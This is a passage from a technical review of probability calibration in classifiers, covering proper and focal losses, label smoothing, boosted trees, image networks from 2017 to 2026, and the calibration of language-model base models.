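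| Focal, exponent 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.75 | the formula above |

In most of these errors, the reported confidence is too low. Hinge loss produces errors in both directions, since 0.73 is too high for an input with a true probability of 0.6 and too low for one with 0.8.

### Why hinge scores cannot be inverted

With squared, exponential and focal loss, each true probability has a different ideal score, so anyone who knows the loss can recover the probability from that score. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) uses the term "proper composite" for a proper loss combined with an invertible function from probabilities to scores. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015) point out in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* that log, squared and exponential loss belong to this family and hinge loss does not.

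Hinge loss fails to recover probabilities because it has a corner. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, proved that wherever a convex loss has a corner, a range of true probabilities q can share one ideal score. For the hinge, that range is everything between one half and 1. The error rate and reinforcement learning rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right have the same defect. Squaring the hinge removes the corner, and the ideal score becomes 2q − 1, as for squared loss.

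People accept the corner in hinge loss because it makes predictions faster. A support vector machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with only some of its training examples, called support vectors, so having fewer of them saves time. Suppose every input has a true probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. With unlimited data and a suitable kernel (the measure of similarity between inputs), 40% of the training examples become support vectors under hinge loss and all of them do under squared hinge loss. Bartlett and Tewari also analyse a mixture of two-thirds hinge and one-third squared hinge. It makes 80% of the examples support vectors, and its scores determine the true probability only when that probability is between 0.25 and 0.75.

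Platt (1999) obtained probabilities from a trained support vector machine by fitting a sigmoid to its scores, a method now called Platt scaling. It can work because machines trained on limited data do not reach the ideal scores of +1 and −1. Their scores still vary, and inputs further from the boundary tend to have more certain labels. But the loss does not determine the slope of that relation, so it has to be estimated from data. If the scores did reach +1 and −1, Platt scaling could report only one probability for each predicted label. The result would be calibrated but have a large refinement error.

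### Boosted trees and the limits of the exact correction

The correct way to convert a boosting score f to a probability is σ(2f), which needs no held-out data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, compared it with Platt scaling on eight data sets. They boosted both stumps, which apply one test to the input, and full decision trees, which apply many. Their baseline is the weighted share of votes for the positive label, which boosting tends to push away from 0 and 1. The table gives the average change in log loss on test data relative to that baseline.

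| Method | Boosted stumps | Boosted full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correction, σ(2f) | −23% | +16% |
| Boosting on log loss instead | −19% | +3% |
| Platt scaling on held-out data | −24% | −21% |

The exact correction works for stumps but does harm for full trees, because full trees can separate the training data. The scores then grow without limit, as the weights do in logistic regression on separable data, and σ(2f) gives probabilities close to 0 and 1. Changing to a proper loss doesn't help, since log loss has no minimum on such data either. Boosted trees thus have an error from the loss, whose formula is known in advance, and a separate error from fitting the training labels too closely, which can be measured only on held-out data.

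### Focal loss as a built-in temperature

A classifier that minimizes expected focal loss can be underconfident or overconfident. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that, with two classes, it is underconfident for every positive exponent, except when the true probability is 0, one half or 1. With more classes, it is still underconfident whenever the top probability is above one half, but it can be overconfident below that. For example, with 1,000 classes and an exponent of 2, it reports a top probability of 0.10 when the true probability is about 0.084 and the other classes are equally likely.

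They also proved that an exact formula recovers the true probabilities for any number of classes, without changing the predicted label. On simulated data with three classes, small networks trained with log loss and with focal loss had about the same error rate. The focal-loss networks were underconfident, and the formula brought their ECE almost to zero. Temperature scaling helped, but left a large gap between the reported and true probabilities.

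Temperature scaling comes much closer to the exact formula when there are only two classes. In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) proved that focal loss is a proper loss applied to the model's probabilities after a fixed function has made them more extreme. Training therefore scores the function's output, but people using the model read the probabilities from before the function is applied. With an exponent of 2 and two classes, those probabilities are nearly the same as the ones obtained by dividing the correct logits by 2.7. The approximation gets worse with three or four classes, which may explain the gap that temperature scaling left in the simulation.

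Someone who trains with focal loss therefore chooses a temperature above 1 before seeing how overconfident the model will be. This can still improve calibration. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained image networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and found that the exponent with the lowest ECE was 0 (plain log loss) for a network with 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. With only a tenth of the training images, it was 3 for the deepest network. The best exponent was larger with more parameters and with fewer examples, as one would expect if the loss offsets overconfidence from overfitting.

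When the two errors cancel, correcting only one makes calibration worse. The exact formula did this to standard CIFAR-10 networks, removing the underconfidence but leaving the overconfidence. It greatly improved networks trained on the larger SVHN data set, where the underconfidence was the bigger error. Focal loss did worse than log loss on most of 30 other data sets. A temperature fitted on held-out data is more dependable than the formula because it adapts to each model.

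### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps the log loss and changes the labels. With two classes and a smoothing parameter of 0.1, the target for the correct label is 0.95 instead of 1, and the target for the other label is 0.05. Log loss is proper, so the ideal report is the average target,

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.9q + 0.05

A true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.77, and 0.95 becomes 0.905. The ideal report is always slightly underconfident. Subtracting 0.05 and then dividing by 0.9 recovers the true probability.

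Combining label smoothing with focal loss adds their distortions. With smoothed labels and a focal exponent of 2, the confidence that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.61 when the true probability is 0.8. Consistent with this, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the ECE of image networks trained with smoothed labels rose steeply with the focal exponent. After they applied the exact correction for focal loss, the exponent had little effect on ECE.

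The two methods also behave differently on data that the model can fit perfectly. Focal loss, like log loss, keeps falling as the probability of each training label approaches 1, so the weights still grow without bound. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.95, or a logit of 2.94, and rises for larger logits. Smoothing therefore keeps the logits on the training data finite, but it does not calibrate them for new data, because the smoothing parameter sets the 0.95 regardless of the model's accuracy. A model that assigns a probability of about 0.95 to its predictions on new inputs but is right 80% of the time is overconfident.

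### When the model has the wrong shape

A proper loss read through its own link can also give wrong probabilities if no model in the class matches the world. An earlier example was the logistic classifier that Clarté and colleagues fitted to probit labels, whose gap at 75% levels off near 0.0011 as data become plentiful. The true scores there have standard deviation 1 and the label noise has standard deviation 2. In that limit the learned direction is exact, and the gap formula reduces to

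gap(p) = p − Φ(z/(2R))

where z is the logit of p, R is the length of the learned weights and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training can adjust only R, and log loss is lowest at about R = 0.82, which leaves the small gap at 75%. If the labels had followed a logistic law, the gap would have vanished. The curvature of the link is a separate matter, since its effect on the gap disappears as κ goes to zero.

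The gap at 75% is unusually small because the two curves cross near 0.78. The same formula gives a gap of about −0.010 at 90% and −0.014 at 95%, so predictions at these levels are slightly underconfident. Fewer than 1% of inputs receive a prediction of 90% or more for either label, so these inputs have little influence on R.

With other data the mismatch can be severe. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature x, which is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the negative class and from −1 to 3 in the positive class. The true probability of the positive class is 0 when x is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Even with unlimited data, the best logistic regression predicts roughly σ(1.45x). Its 75% predictions occur near x = 0.76 and are correct half the time, while its 90% predictions are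 always correct.

A model that always reports 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, and logistic regression could produce this model with a weight of zero. But its log loss is 0.69, while σ(1.45x) achieves about 0.42, so minimising the loss favours σ(1.45x) over the calibrated model. Platt scaling would not help, because training has already found the best slope and offset. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a neural network for which Platt scaling made calibration worse over parts of the range. Isotonic regression, which can fit any increasing curve, could correct the calibration in this example, but it needs more data. On boosted trees, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it did worse than Platt scaling with fewer than about 2,000 held-out cases.

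### What a proper loss guarantees

Under log loss, a model whose expected loss is close to that of the true probabilities must have probabilities close to them too. Kotłowski and Dembczyński bound the average squared error of the probabilities by half the excess loss, so an excess of 0.02 means a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) proves that such a bound exists only for strictly proper losses, whose expected value is minimised only by the true probability. It also proves that, for a broad class of these losses, halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the excess loss to about a quarter.

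These bounds help little when the model class does not contain the truth, because the excess loss then stays large. Błasiok and colleagues replace closeness to the truth with a weaker condition on the model's outputs alone. In its simplest form, the condition is that no remapping of the model's probabilities lowers its expected loss. For any strictly proper loss, this holds exactly when the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

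To prove this, take all the inputs to which the classifier gives probability p. If a fraction p of them are positive, p is the best single report for that group because the loss is proper. Otherwise, reporting the actual fraction lowers the loss.

Real classifiers are never perfectly calibrated, so the main theorem is about approximate calibration. It allows only gentle adjustments, which change each probability by an amount h(p) that never varies faster than p itself. Let G be the largest reduction in expected squared loss (the average of (y − p)², with y now 1 or 0) that such an adjustment can achieve. Let S be the smooth calibration error, which Fujisawa and Futami's bound for penalised classifiers also uses. Then

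S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

The first inequality follows from adding b·h(p) to every probability, where h is at most 1 in absolute value and b is the average of h(p)(y − p). This changes the squared loss by −2b² plus at most b², so the loss falls by at least b². If no gentle adjustment lowers the loss by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. Conversely, the second inequality implies that adjusting a nearly calibrated classifier can lower its loss only slightly.

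For log loss, the adjustments apply to the logits and may shift them by up to 4. If no adjustment lowers the log loss by more than 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. This measure can miss severe underconfidence, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. A gentle adjustment can at most double the difference between two logits, so it can hardly separate reported probabilities that are all almost exactly 50%.

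A model can meet the condition without being accurate, as the forecaster who says "30%" every morning does. Whether a model meets it depends on whether its model class can carry out the adjustments itself. A decision tree can relabel its leaves, and a neural network can compute a gentle curve with a few extra layers, but logistic regression cannot apply such a curve to its output. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that well-trained deep networks are often calibrated because, if a simple adjustment still lowered the loss, further training or an added layer would have found it. They present this as a heuristic, and it assumes that training finds such improvements.

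### Population loss and training loss

The theorem applies to the expected loss over the whole population, not the training loss. On separable data, a classifier with a very large weight norm gives every training label a probability near 1. It is right every time, so it is calibrated on the training set and no adjustment can noticeably lower its training loss. On new cases, however, dividing its logits by a temperature can lower the loss a great deal, as in the earlier worked example.

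The difference also appears when the training data are not separable. In logistic regression with no penalty, the temperature that best fits the training data is exactly 1, because training has already fitted the length of the weight vector. On new data the best temperature is higher, about 1.9 in the earlier example with ten examples per parameter.

We can check whether the condition holds by measuring how much a fitted correction lowers the loss on held-out data. Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error the same way. The training loss is a better guide when a model sees each example only once, because its loss on an example it has not yet trained on is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. Błasiok and colleagues note that many large language models are trained this way, in a single pass over the data.

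## Image classifiers from 2017 to 2026

Real image classifiers train every layer, so none of the solved models describes them fully, and only measurements can show whether a larger network reports worse probabilities. In 2017, larger networks were clearly more overconfident. By 2021, size made little difference, and in 2025 some of the most accurate networks were underconfident. Much of this makes sense if we compare a network's results on its training images with its results on new ones.

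### Larger and more overconfident networks in 2017

In 2005, neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this no longer held. They trained several convolutional networks on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100 and tested them on 10,000 others. LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, made far more errors than the newer networks but was much better calibrated.

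| Network | Test error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.5% | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 28.0% | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The Wide ResNet's average confidence was 87%, as Bai and colleagues note, but it was right only 72% of the time.

These networks differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also varied one property of a ResNet at a time. Adding layers to a network with 64 filters per layer raised the ECE substantially, as did adding filters to a network with 14 layers. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

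The solved models explain only part of this. Logistic regression becomes more overconfident as κ grows, but the theory applies only up to the separation threshold, and the larger of these networks could fit nearly every training label. Beyond the threshold, the random features model predicts that overconfidence falls with width, but Guo and colleagues did not observe this. If each network were trained indefinitely without a penalty, its ECE would rise to its test error, so the more accurate networks would have lower ECE, but they had higher ECE.

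The networks were probably still far from that limit, with the larger ones closer to it. The 110-layer ResNet's ECE was 59% of its test error, while LeNet's was 11%. Once a network fits its training images, it can lower the loss only by becoming more confident, and a network that fits them sooner has more of its training time left to do so.

Results from another 110-layer ResNet support this explanation. Cutting the learning rate after 250 epochs sharply lowered both its test error and its log loss on test images. The log loss then rose again, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. Logistic regression on separable data behaves the same way, because its weights keep growing after its predicted labels have nearly settled. This is also why it can help to use refinement error to decide when to stop training, and fit a temperature afterwards.

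Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues could not determine why, and none of the solved models includes batch normalisation.

### Penalties on weights and on logits

Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, much like a ridge penalty. When Guo and colleagues increased it in a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well past the point where accuracy was best. The ridge model predicts that calibration peaks at a larger penalty than accuracy when most features are about equally informative.

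The match is imperfect because weight decay controls a deep network's logits only indirectly. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a range of decay rates, none of which produced logits of the size that temperature scaling would have given. At 0.003 and above, all the weights collapsed to zero, while at 0.001 and below, the logits stayed far too large.

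Penalising the logits themselves worked better. Joo and Chung added the average squared size of the logits to the training loss, with these results on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Accuracy, without and with penalty | ECE, without and with penalty | Typical logit size, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.6%, 75.8% | 0.140, 0.055 | 43.8, 10.6 |
| VGG-16 | 72.0%, 72.7% | 0.169, 0.108 | 23.0, 9.3 |

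The penalty cut the ResNet's ECE by 60% without changing the number of parameters. As in the ridge model, logit size accounts for much of the overconfidence. Both networks remained overconfident, so they would still need a correction on held-out data.

### One temperature against ten thousand parameters

Fitting a single temperature to 5,000 held-out images reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 0.165 to 0.013. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, an ECE of 0.013 is not much higher than a perfectly calibrated network would get by chance. The theory of logistic regression predicts that a single temperature should work, because excess length in the weight vector and error in its direction both make the logits too large by a roughly constant factor.

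Guo and colleagues also tried two more flexible corrections. Vector scaling fits a separate factor and offset for each class. The factors came out nearly equal, and the ECE was again 0.013. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with an arbitrary weighted sum of all 100, which requires 10,100 parameters. It raised the ECE to 0.255, worse than with no correction, and the test error to 38.8%.

Matrix scaling is a logistic regression on the network's logits, and it can have more parameters than there are held-out images to fit. It then suffers from the same miscalibration it is supposed to correct. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it would need about a million parameters for 25,000 held-out images, and the fit did not converge. Theory predicts this, because log loss has no minimum on separable data.

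### Newer architectures in 2021

By 2021, the link between size and overconfidence was much weaker. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Some of the newest did not use convolutions, such as Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. These non-convolutional models were among the most accurate and the best calibrated.

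Within a family, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images. But calibration differed more between families, and neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained those differences. In BiT, a family of convolutional networks, the ECE hardly changed when the pretraining data grew more than 200-fold. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture strongly affects calibration.

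Model families also differ in their training methods, which weakens that conclusion. Label smoothing, for instance, made some of the models underconfident. Changing the number of bins could also reverse the slight trend with size. The theory of logistic regression predicts a trend in the same direction, but no solved model includes pretraining or the choice between convolutions and patches.

### The gap between training images and new ones

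Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offer an explanation that covers both the 2017 and the 2021 results. They start from an inequality that is true of any model:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

A model that is calibrated on its training set can therefore be miscalibrated on new data only as far as the two ECEs differ. The inequality is useful because of two regularities that Carrell and colleagues observed in networks trained with log loss:

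- The training ECE stays close to zero throughout training, even while the network still misclassifies many training images.
- The two ECEs never differ by more than the two error rates do.

Together, these two regularities imply that the test ECE is at most about the test error minus the training error. Both are empirical, and Carrell and colleagues say that both have exceptions.

A simple argument shows why the error rates might set the limit. Suppose a network is right on 98% of its training images, and its average confidence on them is also 98%. It predicts without the labels, so it may be nearly as confident on new images. If it is right on only 80% of those, its average confidence is 18 percentage points too high, which is the difference between the error rates. In practice, networks are usually somewhat less confident on new images, so the excess is smaller. Joo and Chung's measurements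 support the argument. Throughout training on CIFAR-100, the average log of the top probability was very similar on training and unseen images, but the log loss was not.

Logistic regression without a penalty shows the same pattern. As training continues indefinitely on separable data, its test ECE rises to its test error, the highest value the second regularity allows. Ridge penalties, label smoothing and focal loss can break the first regularity by leaving a model underconfident on its own training data.

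*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that the binned calibration error is similar on training and test data if a wide class of statistics of the inputs, labels and predictions all have similar averages on both. This is a strong condition, and a network that has memorised its training labels violates it.

### Many passes or one

Carrell and colleagues tested the explanation on CIFAR-5m, a collection of several million artificial images that imitate CIFAR-10. They trained two copies of a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks. One copy made 100 passes over the same 10,000 images, while the other made a single pass over a million images, so both processed the same number of images in total.

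Early in training, the two copies behaved alike, and the network with 10,000 images had an ECE below 0.05 even when its test error was above 20%. After about 1,000 training steps, it began to make most of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more. By step 4,032, its training error and training ECE were near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The ECE of the network that always saw new images stayed at or below 0.05 throughout training.

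The copies had the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone can't have caused the overconfidence. The ratio κ doesn't explain it alone either. A small Vision Transformer usually has around 20 million parameters, which would make κ about 2,000 for the first copy and 20 for the second. Both would then count as overparameterized, yet only one was badly calibrated.

The number of passes affects whether training corrects overconfidence. Once a network has fitted all 10,000 labels, extra confidence can only lower its training loss. In a single pass, every image is new to the network, so if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, its loss on the next images is higher and training pushes the confidence back down. Błasiok and colleagues' result on proper losses is therefore relevant to the second copy but not to the first.

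This also accounts for an exception in the 2017 results. A 152-layer ResNet trained on about 598,000 images of house numbers had an ECE of only 0.004, although it was deeper than any of the networks in the table. Its test error was 2%, so it could exceed the training error by at most 2 percentage points. Because the task was easier and the data set was larger, this comparison does not separate their effects.

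The gap also appears in vision models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven such models, which report a confidence for every pixel. All were overconfident wherever true distances were available for comparison. When the part of the network that outputs the confidence was trained until its loss could fall no further, it was calibrated on training frames but overconfident on held-out ones. A correction with two constants for each model and data set removed most of the error on average, but not scene by scene.

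### Calibration and the curvature of the loss

A network's calibration also depends on the algorithm that trains it. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked ECE and the curvature of the training loss throughout training. Curvature, or sharpness, measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in the direction that raises it most. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units on CIFAR-10, using five algorithms. The table gives the correlation over time between curvature and ECE.

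| Training algorithm | ECE on training images | ECE on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Gradient descent on small batches (SGD) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM, which seeks regions of low curvature | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon, which evens out steps across directions | 0.63 | −0.10 |

On training images, curvature and ECE rise and fall together because both depend on the margins. If a two-class network gives the true label probability p, the curvature of the log loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), and the shortfall in confidence is 1 − p. When the margin is large, both shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−margin). Morosini and colleagues prove a version of this for K classes. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, its training ECE lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where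 Q is the average of e^(−margin) over those images.

For new images, only the upper bound holds, and it is usually too loose to be useful. A misclassified image has a negative margin, so its e^(−margin) is above 1. With ten classes and an error rate of 20%, the bound is at least 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, but the ECE cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore does not predict the high correlations on test images, and networks trained with AdamW or Muon do not show them.

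With the Muon optimizer, expected calibration error (ECE) fell to nearly zero on the training data but stayed high on the test data. Logistic regression on separable data shows the same gap.

Morosini and colleagues then added two penalties to the log loss. One discourages predictions that change when someone alters the image slightly to mislead the network, and the other discourages margins that change quickly with the input. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with each algorithm.

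| Training algorithm | Accuracy, log loss alone | ECE, log loss alone | ECE with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The improvement for Muon is large, but the one for SAM is smaller than the variation between runs. The third column is the most relevant to the question of size, because it shows that the same network on the same data had an ECE from 0.020 to 0.081, depending on the algorithm. Accuracy on new images also varied, which may explain part of the algorithm's effect on ECE. These are small experiments, and nobody knows yet whether the pattern holds for large networks.

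### Underconfident networks in 2025

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on 45,000 ImageNet photographs. Three were older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer), and three were newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) that had first been trained on a larger collection with about 22,000 classes. The newer networks were more accurate, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident and had higher ECEs.

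ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling, this time with a temperature below 1, reduced its ECE to 0.016. The Vision Transformer's ECE fell to 0.021.

Size does not explain the difference. BEiT and the Vision Transformer were both the standard "base" size and had similar designs, but of the two, only BEiT was underconfident. Hekler and colleagues tested only one size of each network, so their results can't show how calibration changes as a network grows. They did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but suggest the architecture, pretraining data and training methods as possible causes.

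Label smoothing is a plausible cause, and its effect could be large enough. With 1,000 classes and a common smoothing parameter of 0.1, the target for the correct label is 0.9001. A network that fits the smoothed targets perfectly would assign a confidence of 0.9q + 0.0001 to a class with true probability q. If it were right 86.2% of the time, its average confidence would be 77.6%, which is 8.6 percentage points too low. That is close to ConvNeXt's ECE, although the match does not prove that smoothing caused it. Augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each image, may also contribute.

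The solved models predict underconfidence when the ridge penalty is strong or the loss has a distorted ideal score, and overconfidence for logistic regression trained on plain log loss. The train–test gap is also compatible with underconfidence, because its two regularities apply to networks trained with plain log loss. A network trained on smoothed labels can be underconfident on both training and test images.

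### Shifted images

Every theorem so far assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A camera with a dirty lens breaks this assumption, and the theory then doesn't predict the size or sign of the calibration gap. Researchers have to measure the gap, usually with altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur, snow and compression at five levels of severity. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs, collected in the same way as the originals. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs that ResNet-50 tends to misclassify.

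Older networks become more overconfident as test images shift further from the training data, because their accuracy falls faster than their confidence. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened less in newer model families. They also found that larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on shifted ones, so testing only on ordinary images could lead someone to choose the wrong model.

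The newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested became better calibrated under moderate distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2 their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks improved because they started out underconfident and the shift lowered their accuracy towards their confidence. On ImageNet-A the older networks did much worse than the newer ones, but the comparison is unfair to ResNet because the images were selected using a ResNet's mistakes.

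Correcting this underconfidence can make a network overconfident on degraded images. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on clear images, and 65% for both on blurred ones. A temperature fitted to the clear images raises confidence on them by about 9 points, but it also raises confidence on the blurred images, where confidence already matched accuracy. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.034 at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, and that more elaborate corrections also worsened calibration. Temperature scaling still helped the older ResNet and Vision Transformer on ImageNet-V2 and, to a lesser extent, on the harder ImageNet-A.

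*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in five models for geospatial images. Under the most severe shift, temperature scaling raised the ECE of four models by 0.013 to 0.058 and lowered the fifth's by 0.025. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowered the ECE of all five at that severity, by 0.007 to 0.182. The random features model does not explain so large a benefit, because in that model an ensemble of wide networks makes similar predictions to one wider network.

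The newer networks' robust calibration on ImageNet did not extend to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the ImageNet networks on datasets ranging from 780 breast ultrasound scans to about 109,000 retinal scans. When they corrupted the images of skin lesions, the ECE rose with the error rate in ConvNeXt and BEiT as well as in the older designs. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, and not from architecture. A hospital therefore needs labelled images from its own scanners to check such a network's probabilities before acting on them.

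## Language models after pretraining

Large language models have far more parameters than the image classifiers of 2017, but after pretraining alone their probabilities are often well calibrated. Pretraining adjusts a network to minimize log loss when predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Developers usually train it further to make a chatbot, and this further training tends to make its calibration worse.

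### Three kinds of probability

At each point in a text, a base model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, tokens given a probability of 0.3 come next 30% of the time. The probabilities depend on wording as well as on facts. After "The capital of Australia is", the next word might be "Canberra", but it might also be "a" or "located". If "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.5, the remaining 0.5 may therefore belong partly or wholly to other wordings rather than to other cities.

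Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty. If the prompt lists the options by letter and ends with "Answer:", the next token should be a letter, and the probability the model assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.

For open questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", researchers can add up the probabilities of all replies that mean the same thing.

| Reply | Probability | Meaning |
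|---|---|---|
| Sydney. | 0.30 | Sydney |
| Canberra. | 0.28 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra. | 0.20 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra. | 0.14 | Canberra |
| It's Sydney. | 0.06 | Sydney |
| Melbourne. | 0.02 | Melbourne |

The most probable single reply is "Sydney", but the most probable meaning is Canberra, because the replies that mean Canberra have a total probability of 0.28 + 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.62. Real models have too many possible replies to list, so researchers sample some and group those with the same meaning. If 31 of 50 sampled replies mean Canberra, the estimated confidence is 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.07. The model is calibrated over meanings if, among all questions where the largest group has 62% of the probability, that group's answer is correct 62% of the time.

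### Multiple-choice questions

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that larger versions of T5, an early language model, were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite for image classifiers. The suggested reason for the difference was that data set size does not limit the training of language models.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

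These results depended on the format of the question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model was biased against this option, and 20 solved examples did not help. When judging whether a proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1. It was overconfident there, where people are most likely to act on a prediction without checking it.

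OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, the base model had an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after reinforcement learning. Both figures average the error over all four answer options, so they are lower than the error for the top option alone. If the top option's probability is 10 percentage points too high, the other three are together 10 points too low, and the average error over the four is 5 points. For the top option alone, the two figures would be roughly 0.014 and 0.15.

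In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the calibration of newer base models on MMLU, also averaging over all four answer options.

| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 62.8% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 74.0% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 67.7% | 0.043 |
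| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 81.4% | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 49.5% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 73.0% | 0.103 |

These models are noticeably worse calibrated than the GPT-4 base model, and size makes no consistent difference. However, all six accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of only 285 questions. On a test that small, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of around 0.02. The differences within the Llama and Qwen families are therefore too small to interpret, though the larger Gemma model does seem worse calibrated than the smaller one. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen et al., 2023) had already reported results that partly contradict the claim that larger language models are better calibrated.

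### How predicting tokens can calibrate meanings

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the exact next token, so it is not obvious why the probabilities it assigns to meanings should be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a three-step explanation.

Suppose a model has 70% confidence on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. We could multiply the probability of every reply with the top meaning by 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This lowers the confidence to 60%. The different wordings of each answer keep their relative probabilities, so only the probabilities of the meanings affect the change in log loss. The average saving per question is

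0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

The log loss of a whole reply is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so this adjustment lowers the same loss that pretraining minimises.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model's confidence in the meanings of its replies is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss. The theorem extends Błasiok and colleagues' result on proper losses to whole replies, and it holds for any way of grouping replies, not only by meaning.

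The second step is the assumption that pretraining has already found any adjustment that lowers the loss and is easy for the network to learn.

The third step concerns which adjustments are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to build the adjustment into its choice of each token. If f is the factor for replies with the top meaning, the new probability of a token is proportional to

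old probability × (1 − g + f × g)

where g is the probability that the reply will have the top meaning if it continues with this token. In the Australia example, lowering Canberra from 0.62 to 0.50 requires f = 0.61. Replies that begin with "It's" mean Canberra 77% of the time, so the probability of "It's" must be multiplied by 0.70 before rescaling. The network can make this correction only if it can work out, before writing the first word, where each opening is likely to lead. It does not have to be able to tell which answer is correct.

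A base model should therefore have calibrated meanings if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Only the first step has a full proof. For the other two, Nakkiran and colleagues have proofs of weaker statements. The explanation leads to three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, whatever their size and however they phrase the answer.
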